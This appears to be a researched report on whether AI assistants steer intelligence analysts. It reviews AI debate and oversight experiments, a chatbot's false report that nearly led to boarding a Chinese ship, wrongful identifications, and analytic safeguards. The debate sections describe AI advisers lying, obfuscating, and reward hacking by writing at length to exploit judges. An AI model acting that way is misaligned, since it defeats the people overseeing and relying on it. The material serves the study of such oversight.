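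Quoting more of the text doesn't have the same effect. In Michael and colleagues' study, human consultants quoted more new text per round than debaters did, and revealed 5.8% of the story on average, compared with 3.5% in debates. Judges were still less accurate with consultants than with debaters.

Quotations do help when both sides can use them. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges did worse when advisers could argue but not quote, because an adviser defending a wrong answer could lie more easily. The AI judges did best when they saw only quotations. This fits Parrish and colleagues' finding that selected passages helped human judges but arguments didn't.

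Much of the benefit of debate may come from hearing both sides, even if the advisers never answer each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested an AI judge with one consultant, with two consultants arguing separately for opposite answers, and with a debate. On hard questions, the judge was right 56.7% of the time with one consultant, 62.0% with two and 65.7% with a debate. On easy questions, it was almost as accurate with two consultants (82.2%) as with a debate (82.5%).

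### When the assistant is usually right

Consultancy is a harsh test of a single adviser because researchers make it defend the wrong answer half the time. With Rahman and colleagues' figures, a judge whose adviser was right 90% of the time would be right in

0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 37% = 79%

of cases, which is better than the 70% they found for debate. On these numbers, one adviser does better than a debate if it is right more than about 70% of the time. The calculation assumes that judges would react to a reliable adviser as they did to an unreliable one. In practice they would probably trust it more, and so follow it more often both when it was right and when it was wrong.

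Kenton and colleagues found the same trade-off when the AI adviser defended the answer it would have chosen itself. On questions about a hidden article, the adviser's choice was right 88% of the time, and AI judges were more accurate overall without an opponent arguing against it. Adding an opponent made the judges somewhat less accurate when the adviser was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

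A debate may therefore be more useful for finding an assistant's errors than for replacing its answers. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time, and an analyst who reads a debate without knowing which answer the assistant prefers picks the right one 88% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree in 80% of cases, and the assistant is right in 98.5% of those. In the other 20%, the assistant is right only 55% of the time. These cases contain 88% of its errors, so an agency could send them to someone cleared to open the files. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because the questions an assistant gets wrong are probably harder than average and more likely to mislead the analyst as well.

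### Where opposing advisers fail

An opponent can only reveal evidence it has found. In 67% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong, the adviser arguing for the right answer had chosen poor quotations, often missing one that would have settled the question. Two copies of the same model using the same search tool might both miss the port engineer's note. The analyst would then take the opponent's silence as evidence that no such note existed.

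Using different models may not be enough to keep AI advisers from making the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested panels of small AI models on judging whether answers were correct. The best panel of three beat the best single model by only 0.06 percentage points because the top models shared most of their mistakes. This evidence is indirect, since the models were judging answers rather than advising people, but advisers could also share mistakes. Giving the opposing adviser a different search method might help more than using a different model.

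How advisers present a case can also sway the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories they hadn't read. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or repeated references to an early claim. This moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The experiment had too few participants to show which of the four techniques worked. Ordinary rhetoric may also have a smaller effect, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict.

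Training advisers to win debates could make them better at exploiting the judge. In preliminary tests for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an AI critic with no word limit quickly came to dominate by writing at length, because the AI judge preferred longer text. The researchers expect debate training to produce advisers that exploit the judge unless what they can do is limited.

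Some arguments are too long for anyone to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) analyses a case where an adviser splits a question into many smaller ones and answers all but one correctly, and neither the adviser nor its opponent can feasibly work out which answer is wrong. Suppose the case against the freight company rests on 100 claims about who owned which firm and when, and one false claim undermines it. The opponent may suspect that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to point to the error, and an analyst with time to check ten claims at random has a 10% chance of finding it. To solve this, the paper proposes that the opponent give a probability for each claim instead of naming the false one. The first adviser then earns a reward only by correctly predicting whether a probability is too high or too low. This is a mathematical proposal for training AI systems,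 and an analyst couldn't apply it by hand.

The experiments with hidden stories posed this problem on a much smaller scale than an agency's archive would. In Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge saw 3.5% of a story of roughly 5,000 words, or about 175 words. In an archive of ten million words, 175 words would be less than 0.002%. Opposing advisers would have far more to choose from, and each would be less likely to know about a document that refutes the other.

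### Questions without a list of two answers

In every assigned debate described here, one of the two answers was right. The customs analyst can't count on that, because the company may be evading duty while the advisers argue over whether it is smuggling weapons or trading lawfully. If one of the two explanations is true in 80% of cases, an analyst who picks correctly in 88% of those cases will be right about 70% of the time overall.

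The advisers may even have a shared interest in hiding the truth. A pattern of goods codes with low tariffs would suggest duty evasion. Neither adviser gains much by pointing this out, because it damages the case for lawful trade and offers an explanation for the wrong weights other than weapons. The analyst could instead ask one adviser to argue that the company is smuggling weapons and the other that it isn't. The second adviser would then have a reason to look for duty evasion. These two positions would cover every possibility, although the analyst would still have to work out what the company was doing if it wasn't smuggling weapons.

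Another approach is to have one AI propose an answer and a second, the critic, decide whether to agree with it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, with a weaker AI model as the judge. In three of five combinations of models, adding the critic made judges accept wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without making them reject many more right ones. Further rounds of reply made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough.

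The critic made no difference in the other two combinations, where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to report its objection without checking it. A customs analyst could make the same mistake by noting the second system's objection and moving on. If the objection is that a faulty scale explains the wrong weights, the analyst needs to find out whether the scale was faulty. Programming problems and puzzles are also unusually easy to check because the judge can see the whole problem and test the answer against it, which an analyst can't do without access to the archive.

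AI advisers can also work together instead of arguing opposing sides. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), weaker AI judges did better in 10 of 12 conditions when the advisers collaborated to resolve their disagreements than when they debated. This approach could suit open-ended analysis, since advisers who aren't committed to a side are free to propose a third explanation. But they could also agree on the same mistake, and an analyst who saw only their joint answer would again be relying on a single account of files that only the advisers had read.

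## Has this happened in real investigations?

Computer searches have led investigators to the wrong person, and official inquiries and court cases show how it happened. There is much less evidence about AI assistants in intelligence work. The best-known case is a false report that almost led US forces to board a Chinese ship in 2026. Based on public information, it looks more like a simple chatbot error than an assistant steering analysts.

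### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. CNN first reported this in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a story based on four anonymous sources.

An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest (its cargo list). The chatbot combined open-source information with secret intercepted signals and reached a conclusion about the cargo, according to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

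Two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and one of them and a third source said that military aircraft were already in the air. Officials examined the report closely only just before the planned operation, according to the CNN text quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They found that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called the operation off. One source said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

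Officials have neither confirmed nor denied this account. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately reply to the news agency AFP (The Straits Times, 2026, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*). A Defense Department official told the Daily Beast that the department doesn't comment on specific intelligence reports (Ornedo, 2026, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*).

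Members of Congress have since cited the case in two letters. Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to investigate it (IANS, 2026, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*). In October, two senior House Democrats wrote to President Trump that the incident "could have easily precipitated a war with China" (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). The letters make an official investigation more likely, but they add no evidence, because both rely on press reports. Dozens of documents now describe the incident, and nearly all of them rely on accounts from the same four people.

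The main unknown is how the chatbot went wrong. It may have made up the nuclear components, as the senators suspected when they wrote of "potential AI-hallucination". It may have misread a technical description on the manifest, or confused the company receiving the goods with another of a similar name. Or it may have found documents that pointed to an ordinary cargo and left them out. Only the last would be steering by selection. Nothing in CNN's account makes it more likely than the others, and CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying.

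The second use of AI comes closer to steering, though it affected the report's readers rather than the analyst. Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Officials discovered the chatbot's role only when they investigated further, so the report can't have made it obvious. Nobody has said whether the AI or the analyst left that out.

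Readers needed to know about the chatbot because nuclear cargoes are rare. As with an assistant that flags smugglers, even a chatbot that seldom raises a false alarm could flag more ships without nuclear cargo than ships with it. A commander who knew this might still want to stop the ship, but would probably check the intelligence before sending up aircraft.

Sources told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools, with no single standard for verifying their output. It isn't clear whether this chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Ornedo reports that a former senior official thought the distinction made little difference, because the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

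The senators' letter also mentions press reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in a US strike on Minab, in Iran. If those reports are right, this error differed in that it came from the data, and neither a better model nor a less biased search would have prevented it.

### Brandon Mayfield and the Madrid bombings

The Brandon Mayfield case is older and involved no language model, but investigators examined it far more thoroughly. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag of detonators and sent an image to the FBI. The FBI's software compared it with the prints of tens of millions of people and returned 20 candidates. Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon, was fourth on the list.

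An FBI examiner concluded that the print was Mayfield's, and two colleagues agreed. On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. The FBI stood by its result and arrested Mayfield on 6 May as a material witness, which allowed it to hold him without charge. A fourth examiner, appointed by the court at the defence's request, also said that the print was Mayfield's, on the same day that the Spanish police announced it belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield went free the next day, after two weeks in custody, and the government later apologised and paid him $2 million.

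In 2006, the US Justice Department's Inspector General published *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case*, which found that the error began with a real resemblance. As many as ten details in the print from the bag corresponded to details in Mayfield's. The examiners then began to "find" further details in the blurred print that weren't there, because they had seen them in Mayfield's clear one. They explained away a part that didn't fit by supposing that it came from a separate touch. The colleagues who checked the result knew the first examiner's conclusion, so their agreement was weaker evidence than three independent opinions would have been.

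The examiners did not know Mayfield's religion when they made the match. The FBI's field investigators then learned that he was a Muslim and had once handled a child custody dispute for a man convicted in a terrorism case. The Inspector General concluded that these facts probably made the laboratory less willing to reconsider the match when the Spanish police disagreed. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have re-examined the match more sceptically if it had pointed to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising.

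By then the match was also affecting how investigators read other evidence. They found no record of Mayfield travelling abroad, which should have counted in his favour, but the FBI's statement to the court suggested that he might have travelled under a false name. Aina's theory describes this pattern, in which someone supplies an interpretation that makes either result look incriminating.

The Mayfield case therefore involved both plain error and steering. The software returned the most similar prints, as designed, and the examiners made the mistake. But the search had picked out a man whose print was unusually easy to mistake for the bomber's, and the match then steered the rest of the investigation. The Inspector General's review documents the sequence of events and the flaws in the comparison. The influence of Mayfield's religion is an inference, though an examiner's own admission supports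 it. The later experiment with rearranged fingerprint lists suggests that a candidate's position can matter too, but there is no evidence that being listed fourth harmed Mayfield.

### Why a large database produces close non-matches

The Inspector General also blamed the size of the database and the power of the software to find the closest print in it. Two people's fingerprints rarely look alike, but a search of tens of millions of people gives a rare resemblance many chances to occur. If each unrelated person has a probability p of matching the print this closely, a search of N people will find at least one such person with probability

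1 − (1 − p)^N

The true value of p in Mayfield's case is unknown. Suppose it is one in 20 million.

| People searched | Expected close non-matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000005 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1 million | 0.05 | 5% |
| 10 million | 0.5 | 39% |
| 50 million | 2.5 | 92% |

If detectives already had 100 suspects and one matched this closely, they could be almost certain they had the right person. A search of 50 million people should turn up two or three innocent people who match just as well. If there is a 30% chance that the database also contains the person who left the print, only about 11% of the close matches from such searches will be the right person. The examiner sees the same two images in both cases, just as the customs analyst sees the same five documents whether the assistant searched five items or 40.

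A larger database makes a close match less reliable when the people added are very unlikely to be guilty. If doubling the database's size also doubles the chance that it contains the right person, each close match is as likely to be correct as before. Most of the FBI's records were of people in the United States, and the bombing was in Madrid, so the search added many possible lookalikes and comparatively few plausible suspects. An assistant that searches every company in the world for one that resembles an arms smuggler will have the same problem.

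### Arrests after face-recognition searches

Police face-recognition software also returns a ranked list of lookalikes. It converts a face in a photograph into a list of numbers, then searches a database, often of mugshots or driving licences, for the faces with the closest numbers. Police departments generally tell officers to treat a result as a lead, not as grounds for an arrest. The wrongful arrests show how police can turn a lead into a case with very little new evidence.

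In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a facial recognition search using a poor-quality image from the shop's camera had returned 243 photographs, with his old driving-licence photograph ninth. The person running the search judged it the best match, and a detective put it in a set of six photographs. The detective showed these to a security contractor who had not seen the theft but had watched the video, and she picked Williams. Her choice was not independent evidence, although it appeared to be, because she and the software had both compared his face with the same recording.

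Even a real eyewitness provides much weaker evidence after a search of this kind. Suppose a witness picks the culprit out of a set of photographs 60% of the time, and picks an innocent suspect 10% of the time. An identification then has a likelihood ratio of 6, which would raise a 30% probability that the suspect is the culprit to 72%. But the software selected the suspect because he looks like the culprit. If the witness picks an innocent lookalike 40% of the time, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.5 and the probability rises only to 39%. A detective who treats the identification as independent of the search will be far too confident.

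Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024. Its police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face-recognition result, or solely because a witness picked that person from a photo lineup held directly after such a result. The city also agreed to audit cases since 2017 in which officers used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

The Washington Post published the broadest investigation in January 2025. It examined records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people whom facial recognition software had identified, without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. The Post knew of at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a facial recognition match. Police could probably have ruled out most of these people with basic checks, such as confirming an alibi or comparing tattoos. In one case they had DNA and fingerprints from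 the scene to compare.

In a similar case in April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams, no relation to the Detroit man, on suspicion of exposing himself to a woman in Manhattan. The software had proposed six men, and the woman picked Williams from a set of photographs. The New York Times reported that he was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and that his phone's location put him miles away. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors dropped the case in July.

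In July 2025, police arrested Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, after face-recognition software linked her to images of the suspect. She was in jail for more than five months. Prosecutors dropped the charges in December after her bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, according to 2026 reports in the Fargo press. Those records existed the whole time she was in jail and could have cleared her quickly if anyone had asked for them.

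These cases also combine error with steering. The software or its operator picked the wrong person, and that choice then influenced which photographs the witness saw and which records the police didn't check. The arrests and dropped charges are well documented, but the claim that police would have investigated more carefully if a person had suggested the suspect is an inference. Detectives fixed on the wrong suspect, and witnesses picked out innocent people, long before police had this software. An anonymous tip might have led to some of the same arrests.

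Face recognition has also corrected errors. Andrew Conlyn, a Florida man accused of causing a fatal car crash, said he had been the passenger. His lawyer used face recognition to trace a passer-by who had pulled Conlyn from the wreck, and the passer-by confirmed that Conlyn had been in the passenger seat. Prosecutors dropped the charges. The search identified someone the lawyer already had good reason to look for, and that person supplied evidence that hadn't come from the software.

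### Why nobody can count the cases

People discovered all these errors because independent evidence contradicted them. Spanish police found the man who had left the fingerprint, and phone and bank records placed the suspects far from the crime. Intelligence work seldom produces such evidence. A company wrongly suspected of smuggling may never learn of the suspicion, and has no lawyer who can demand the files. If an assistant leads the customs analyst to clear a real smuggler, the error is even less likely to surface, because nobody has a reason to complain.

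Steering is also harder to recognise than fabrication, because every document in the file can be genuine. A later reviewer who found the conclusion was wrong would probably blame the analyst's judgment. The analyst might well agree, since few participants in Anthropic's trial mentioned the assistant.

The records that could show whether this has happened often don't exist. The US National Archives tells agencies to keep a record of AI use and its results when staff rely on them in making decisions or conducting official business. But Wilkinson reports that agencies decide when a use has gone beyond personal convenience, so the boundary is unclear. An analyst who asks a chatbot for possible explanations, reads the list and writes a report in their own words might reasonably think there is nothing to keep, even though an investigator would need to see that conversation to tell whether the chatbot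 had steered the analyst.

Police records have a similar gap. In 2024, The Washington Post found that officers often concealed their use of face recognition, for example by writing that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means". A defendant who doesn't know about the search can't challenge it, and the case isn't counted.

On the other hand, a failure involving AI makes a better news story than an ordinary intelligence error, and journalists and politicians may blame the software for what was mostly human carelessness. The senators asked investigators to find out whether other serious failures in AI-assisted targeting had gone undisclosed. That is a better way to learn how common such failures are than waiting for leaks, but it would cover only failures that someone inside the military had already recognised.

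We therefore can't calculate a rate from the known cases. If half of all wrongful arrests after face-recognition searches become public, the Post's eight would imply a total of 16, and if one in 100 does, the total would be 800. Even the true total would mean little unless we also knew how many searches police made, how many led to correct arrests, and how many innocent people police would have arrested without the software.

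There is no proven case of an AI assistant steering an intelligence analyst through its choice of hypotheses, but that is just as uninformative. If 50 such cases had occurred, and each had a 2% chance of being recognised and made public, there would still be a 36% chance that none were public. Finding none is therefore weak evidence that there are few.

An agency could get a better estimate by choosing finished cases at random, including ones nobody has questioned, and having reviewers redo them with full access to the files but without seeing the assistant's output. If they reviewed 300 cases and found no steering, the true rate would probably be below 1%. If they found it in 15, the rate would be around 5%, and the agency would know which explanations its assistant tends to leave out. Reviewers would still miss any case where the files lacked evidence pointing to the truth.

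## Which working methods protect the analyst?

An agency that reviews finished cases can find out how often its assistant steered analysts, but by then the reports have gone out. Analysts can protect themselves while a case is open by listing several explanations, committing to an estimate before they see the assistant's, or asking for evidence instead of an answer. Some of these habits have stronger experimental support than others, and the best-known method, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), has done poorly in experiments.

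### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, said in a talk that he had developed ACH to analyse deception, and that CIA analysts were by then using software for it. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book on the psychology of intelligence work, explains the problem it addresses. Most analysts pick the explanation they suspect is right and check whether the evidence supports it. They usually find plenty that does, and fail to notice that most of it would fit other explanations too. Heuer recommends eight steps instead:

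1. List the possible hypotheses, with help from colleagues who have different perspectives.
2. List the important evidence and arguments, including things that should be there but aren't.
3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Work along each row, marking whether the item is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Reconsider the hypotheses, and delete evidence that doesn't help to choose between them.
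5. Work down each column, trying to disprove the hypothesis. The one with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the most likely.
6. Check how much the conclusion depends on a few items that could be wrong or planted.
7. Report how likely every hypothesis is, not just the favourite.
8. Say what future events would suggest that the conclusion was wrong.

A small table for the freight company might look like this.

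| Evidence | Weapons smuggling | Duty evasion | Lawful trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most declared weights are wrong | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| A customer shares an address with a firm that supplied an arms maker | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The wrong goods codes all carry lower tariffs | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Bank records show no unexplained income | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
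| Inconsistencies | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Duty evasion fits the evidence best. The shared address is probably what first made the analyst suspicious, but it fits all three explanations, so the analyst discards it at step 4. The tariffs matter most, because a weapons smuggler would be trying to avoid export controls, not tariffs, and a careless clerk would sometimes pick a code that cost the company money.

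Counting inconsistencies is a crude way to weigh evidence. Suppose two items each count 10 to 1 against hypothesis A, and three items each count 1.5 to 1 against hypothesis B. A has fewer inconsistencies, but if the items are independent, the combined evidence is 100 to 1 against A and only 3.4 to 1 against B. Heuer admits that the ranking is rough and tells readers, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." The US National Academies mention another objection, that ACH ignores how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand. A far-fetched hypothesis tailored to the facts can therefore rank above a common explanation with one inconsistency.

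The method is also slow. Five hypotheses and 40 items of evidence make 200 cells, which would take over three hours to fill in at a minute each.

### What the tests of ACH found

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a randomised test with 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation. Half took a half-day course in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and then had to use it, while the other half used whatever approach they liked. Everyone had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 facts about him, such as the language he spoke. The analysts knew how common each trait was in each tribe, and that the tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. By Bayes' rule, the third tribe was the most likely, with a probability of 46%.

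Of the analysts using ACH, 36% chose the right tribe, compared with 33% of the untrained group and the 25% expected from guessing. Only 12% of the ACH group took the tribes' population shares into account, compared with 52% of the untrained group, which fits the National Academies' objection. Among the final conclusions that the researchers could check, only 64% in the ACH group matched the analyst's own working, compared with all of them in the untrained group.

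The course did improve some habits. In the ACH group, 60% checked whether their conclusion would survive a change in assumptions, compared with 4% of the others, and many more considered which evidence distinguished between the tribes. Accuracy didn't noticeably improve, but with about 25 analysts in each group, the true effect could be anywhere from roughly 24 points worse to 29 points better. The two groups also worked more similarly than the design suggests, because 16 of the 25 untrained analysts drew a table anyway, and only five of the trained ones judged the hypotheses solely by inconsistent evidence, as ACH requires.

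Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, examined the probabilities from the same experiment. The ACH users' probabilities were slightly less accurate. They were also less coherent, meaning that they followed basic rules, such as adding up to 100%, less closely.

*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) also found that ACH didn't improve accuracy and made probabilities less coherent. A method based on Bayes' rule didn't improve accuracy either. Accuracy improved a lot when the researchers adjusted people's probabilities afterwards to make them coherent, and when they combined several people's estimates. An agency could do both with little effort, although combining estimates works best if the analysts haven't all read the same assistant's answer first.

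Defenders of ACH object that these tasks are artificial, because real analysts don't receive exact numbers from perfectly reliable sources. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) answered part of this objection in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*. They gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases in which a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. The evidence used words such as "likely" and came from informants of varying reliability. ACH users' judgments were no more coherent than a control group's. The test didn't measure accuracy, though, and the participants weren't analysts.

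Karvetski and Mandel also report that, in the experiment with Irwin, ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as independent, and did so even more when the overlap was more obvious. An AI assistant could easily make this problem worse. If it listed five reprints of one news story in separate rows of the table, the customs analyst might well count all five.

Other tests looked at confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or use evidence that supports a preferred explanation. Martha Whitesmith's 2019 experiment with an intelligence scenario found that ACH reduced neither this bias nor the effect of the order in which people read the evidence. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students a criminal case and instructions on either ACH or bias in general. Both groups ended up equally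 convinced of the suspect's guilt. Both already preferred questions that could clear him, so ACH had little bias to remove. An earlier experiment described in Lehner and Adelman's *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* found that ACH helped people with no analytic experience, but the experiment had only 24 participants.

By contrast, the Federation of American Scientists (2006) cites a 2000 study in which Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, found that ACH had significant advantages over less formal approaches. Heuer also values the table because it records how an analyst reached a conclusion and helps colleagues find exactly where they disagree. The record is useful even if the answer is no better, but there is little evidence that the table helps colleagues locate their disagreements.

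Participants in the tribe and graffiti experiments were given all the hypotheses, so the experiments couldn't show whether ACH's first step helps people think of an explanation that nobody has given them. This is the most important gap for analysts who use an assistant. Dhami and colleagues mention two small studies of 27 junior engineers in which ACH users didn't consistently come up with more hypotheses than users of two other techniques. Listing alternatives still seems worthwhile because people judged the shortened fault trees so badly, but ACH's reputation isn't good evidence that it works.

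### When the assistant fills in the table

Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the UK's defence science laboratory, says that it is probably easier to design AI for structured methods than for an analyst's intuition. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is an obvious candidate. An assistant could fill in 200 cells of an ACH matrix in seconds, which would remove the method's main drawback, the time it takes, but also most of the thinking that was supposed to help the analyst.

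The table would also leave out whatever the assistant left out. If the assistant doesn't list duty evasion, the tariff row no longer helps distinguish between the remaining explanations, and the analyst deletes it in step 4. If the assistant also lists only the evidence its search found, the income row is lost too, because no document states that the company has no unexplained income.

| Version of the table | Weapons smuggling | Duty evasion | Lawful trade |
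|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Duty evasion missing, tariff row deleted | 1 | Not listed | 1 |
| Income row also missing | 0 | Not listed | 1 |

Weapons smuggling now has the fewest inconsistencies. Every mark in the last version is correct, and the assistant has followed the method properly.

An analyst can guard against this by writing the hypotheses that head the columns before asking the assistant for any. For each one, the analyst then asks what the records should contain if it were true and has the assistant look for that, so that missing evidence can get into the table. Heuer also advises keeping a separate list of the deleted items. Any item on it that fits none of the hypotheses is worth re-examining, because the right hypothesis may be missing. These precautions follow from how the method works, but none of the ACH experiments described here involved an AI assistant.

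### Judging before seeing the assistant's answer

A simpler method than ACH is to write down a judgment before opening the assistant's answer. The customs analyst lists the plausible explanations, gives each a probability and notes what evidence would change it. The analyst can do this even without access to the archive, because the initial tip and the general rate of smuggling are enough for a rough estimate.

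In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three kinds of "cognitive forcing", meaning designs that make people think before they accept a suggestion. Their 199 participants chose ingredient swaps to cut the carbohydrates in a meal, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, others had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than designs that simply showed the suggestion with an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best. The benefit was also smaller for people who get less enjoyment from demanding thought, and they may be the analysts who most need protection.

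A 2024 study by Ujué Agudo and colleagues used a task closer to investigative work. In two experiments, participants judged defendants with support from what they believed was an AI system. Incorrect support made their judgments less accurate, particularly if they saw it before making a judgment of their own.

Judging first can also make people too attached to their own answer. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this method with 19 veterinary radiologists, who read animal X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. If an assistant is usually right, this reluctance to agree could cause more errors than it prevents. People also sometimes abandon a prior view when they are given a fluent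 argument against it. In Anthropic's trial, analysts who already had a view still switched 60% of the time when the assistant disagreed.

Writing down an estimate before reading the assistant's summary can help an analyst notice a change in their view and work out how much evidence it requires. Suppose the analyst puts the probability of weapons smuggling at 15% before reading the summary and 70% afterward. The odds have gone from 0.18 to 2.33, so the new evidence needs a likelihood ratio of about 13, meaning it must be about 13 times as likely if weapons are being smuggled as if they are not. If the summary contains only wrong weights and a shared address, the analyst has raised the estimate too much.

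*Narrative Scaffolding* (Huang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) goes further by building the assistant around the analyst's own account. Analysts write what they think is going on, and the AI responds with charts that bear on each sentence. The software also records how the account changes. Twenty people tried both this system and an AI tool that waits for questions. With the new system, they explored more widely, reflected more and produced accounts that were easier to defend. The study doesn't show that they reached more correct conclusions.

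In a survey by the same researchers, 39 of 48 people who work with data said their goals lacked detail when they began exploring. Asking analysts for precise probabilities at that stage might produce arbitrary numbers that they then feel bound to defend. A list of explanations with rough odds would probably be enough.

If an office handles 300 cases a month and a first estimate takes 20 minutes, making first estimates in every case takes 100 hours a month. Some of that time could be spent on routine cases where nobody will act on the answer. The office could instead require a first estimate in every case that might lead to a raid and in a random sample of the rest. It could still measure how often the assistant changes analysts' minds.

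### Revealing information in a fixed order

Forensic scientists developed a stricter version of judging first, in which an examiner marks and records the details of the crime-scene print before looking at any suspect's print. This is meant to prevent the error in the Mayfield case, where examiners read details from one print into another.

In a 2015 study by Bradford Ulery and colleagues, 170 fingerprint examiners marked the details in a crime-scene print, compared it with a known person's print and revised their marks if necessary. When examiners declared a match, they had added or removed details in about 90% of cases. Most of those matches were correct, so a revision isn't proof of bias. But in the one false match, the examiner had added almost all the matching details after seeing the second print. A supervisor who saw only the final version, without a record of the original marks, couldn't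 have known this.

Background information can have a similar effect. In 2006, Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints and told them that it was the FBI's mistaken match from Madrid. Each pair was actually one that the examiner had judged a match in past casework. This time, three said that the prints didn't match, one couldn't decide, and one still judged them a match.

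Dror and others recommend linear sequential unmasking. Examiners start with the evidence from the crime scene, record their findings, and only then see the suspect's sample. They can revise their findings but must document any changes. A later version, by Dror and Jeff Kukucka, covers other kinds of expert decisions. It orders information by how relevant, objective and potentially biasing it is.

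A customs office could apply the same principle to its assistant. The analyst would first read the port's referral and a few records picked at random, and write down some explanations. The assistant would then show its own explanations in no particular order, followed by the evidence for and against each one. Its ranking and summary would come last. At each stage, the software would save the analyst's current estimate.

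Working in this fixed order would take more time, and somebody has to decide what counts as biasing. A tip that the company supplies an arms maker might bias an analyst's reading of an invoice, but it might also explain the invoice. The forensic experiments provide stronger evidence that bias occurs than that a fixed order prevents it. For intelligence analysis with an AI assistant, a fixed order is a recommendation that still needs testing. It also can't help if the analyst never sees the decisive record.

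### Asking for evidence instead of an answer

Having an AI explain its answers can increase blind trust, even though developers often add explanations to prevent it. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested explanations with people judging the tone of reviews and answering law school admission questions. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and didn't improve the combined performance of person and AI.

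Explanations can help when they make an answer easy to check. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies in which 731 participants worked on mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when checking them took much less effort than solving the maze, but not when it took about as much. An analyst who can open an invoice can easily check an explanation that cites a wrong weight on it, but an explanation based on a pattern across two million emails is hard to check, so it may only make the answer more persuasive.

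In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed that AI systems should often stop recommending answers. In his "evaluative AI", the person chooses the hypotheses and the system provides evidence for and against each one. The customs analyst might ask about duty evasion and see the low-tariff codes as evidence for it and an overpaid customs bill as evidence against it. The assistant wouldn't recommend an explanation.

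Thao Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of this in 2024 on judgments about house prices. Their system measured each piece of evidence by its "weight of evidence":

weight of e for h = log [ P(e if h is true) / P(e if h is false) ]

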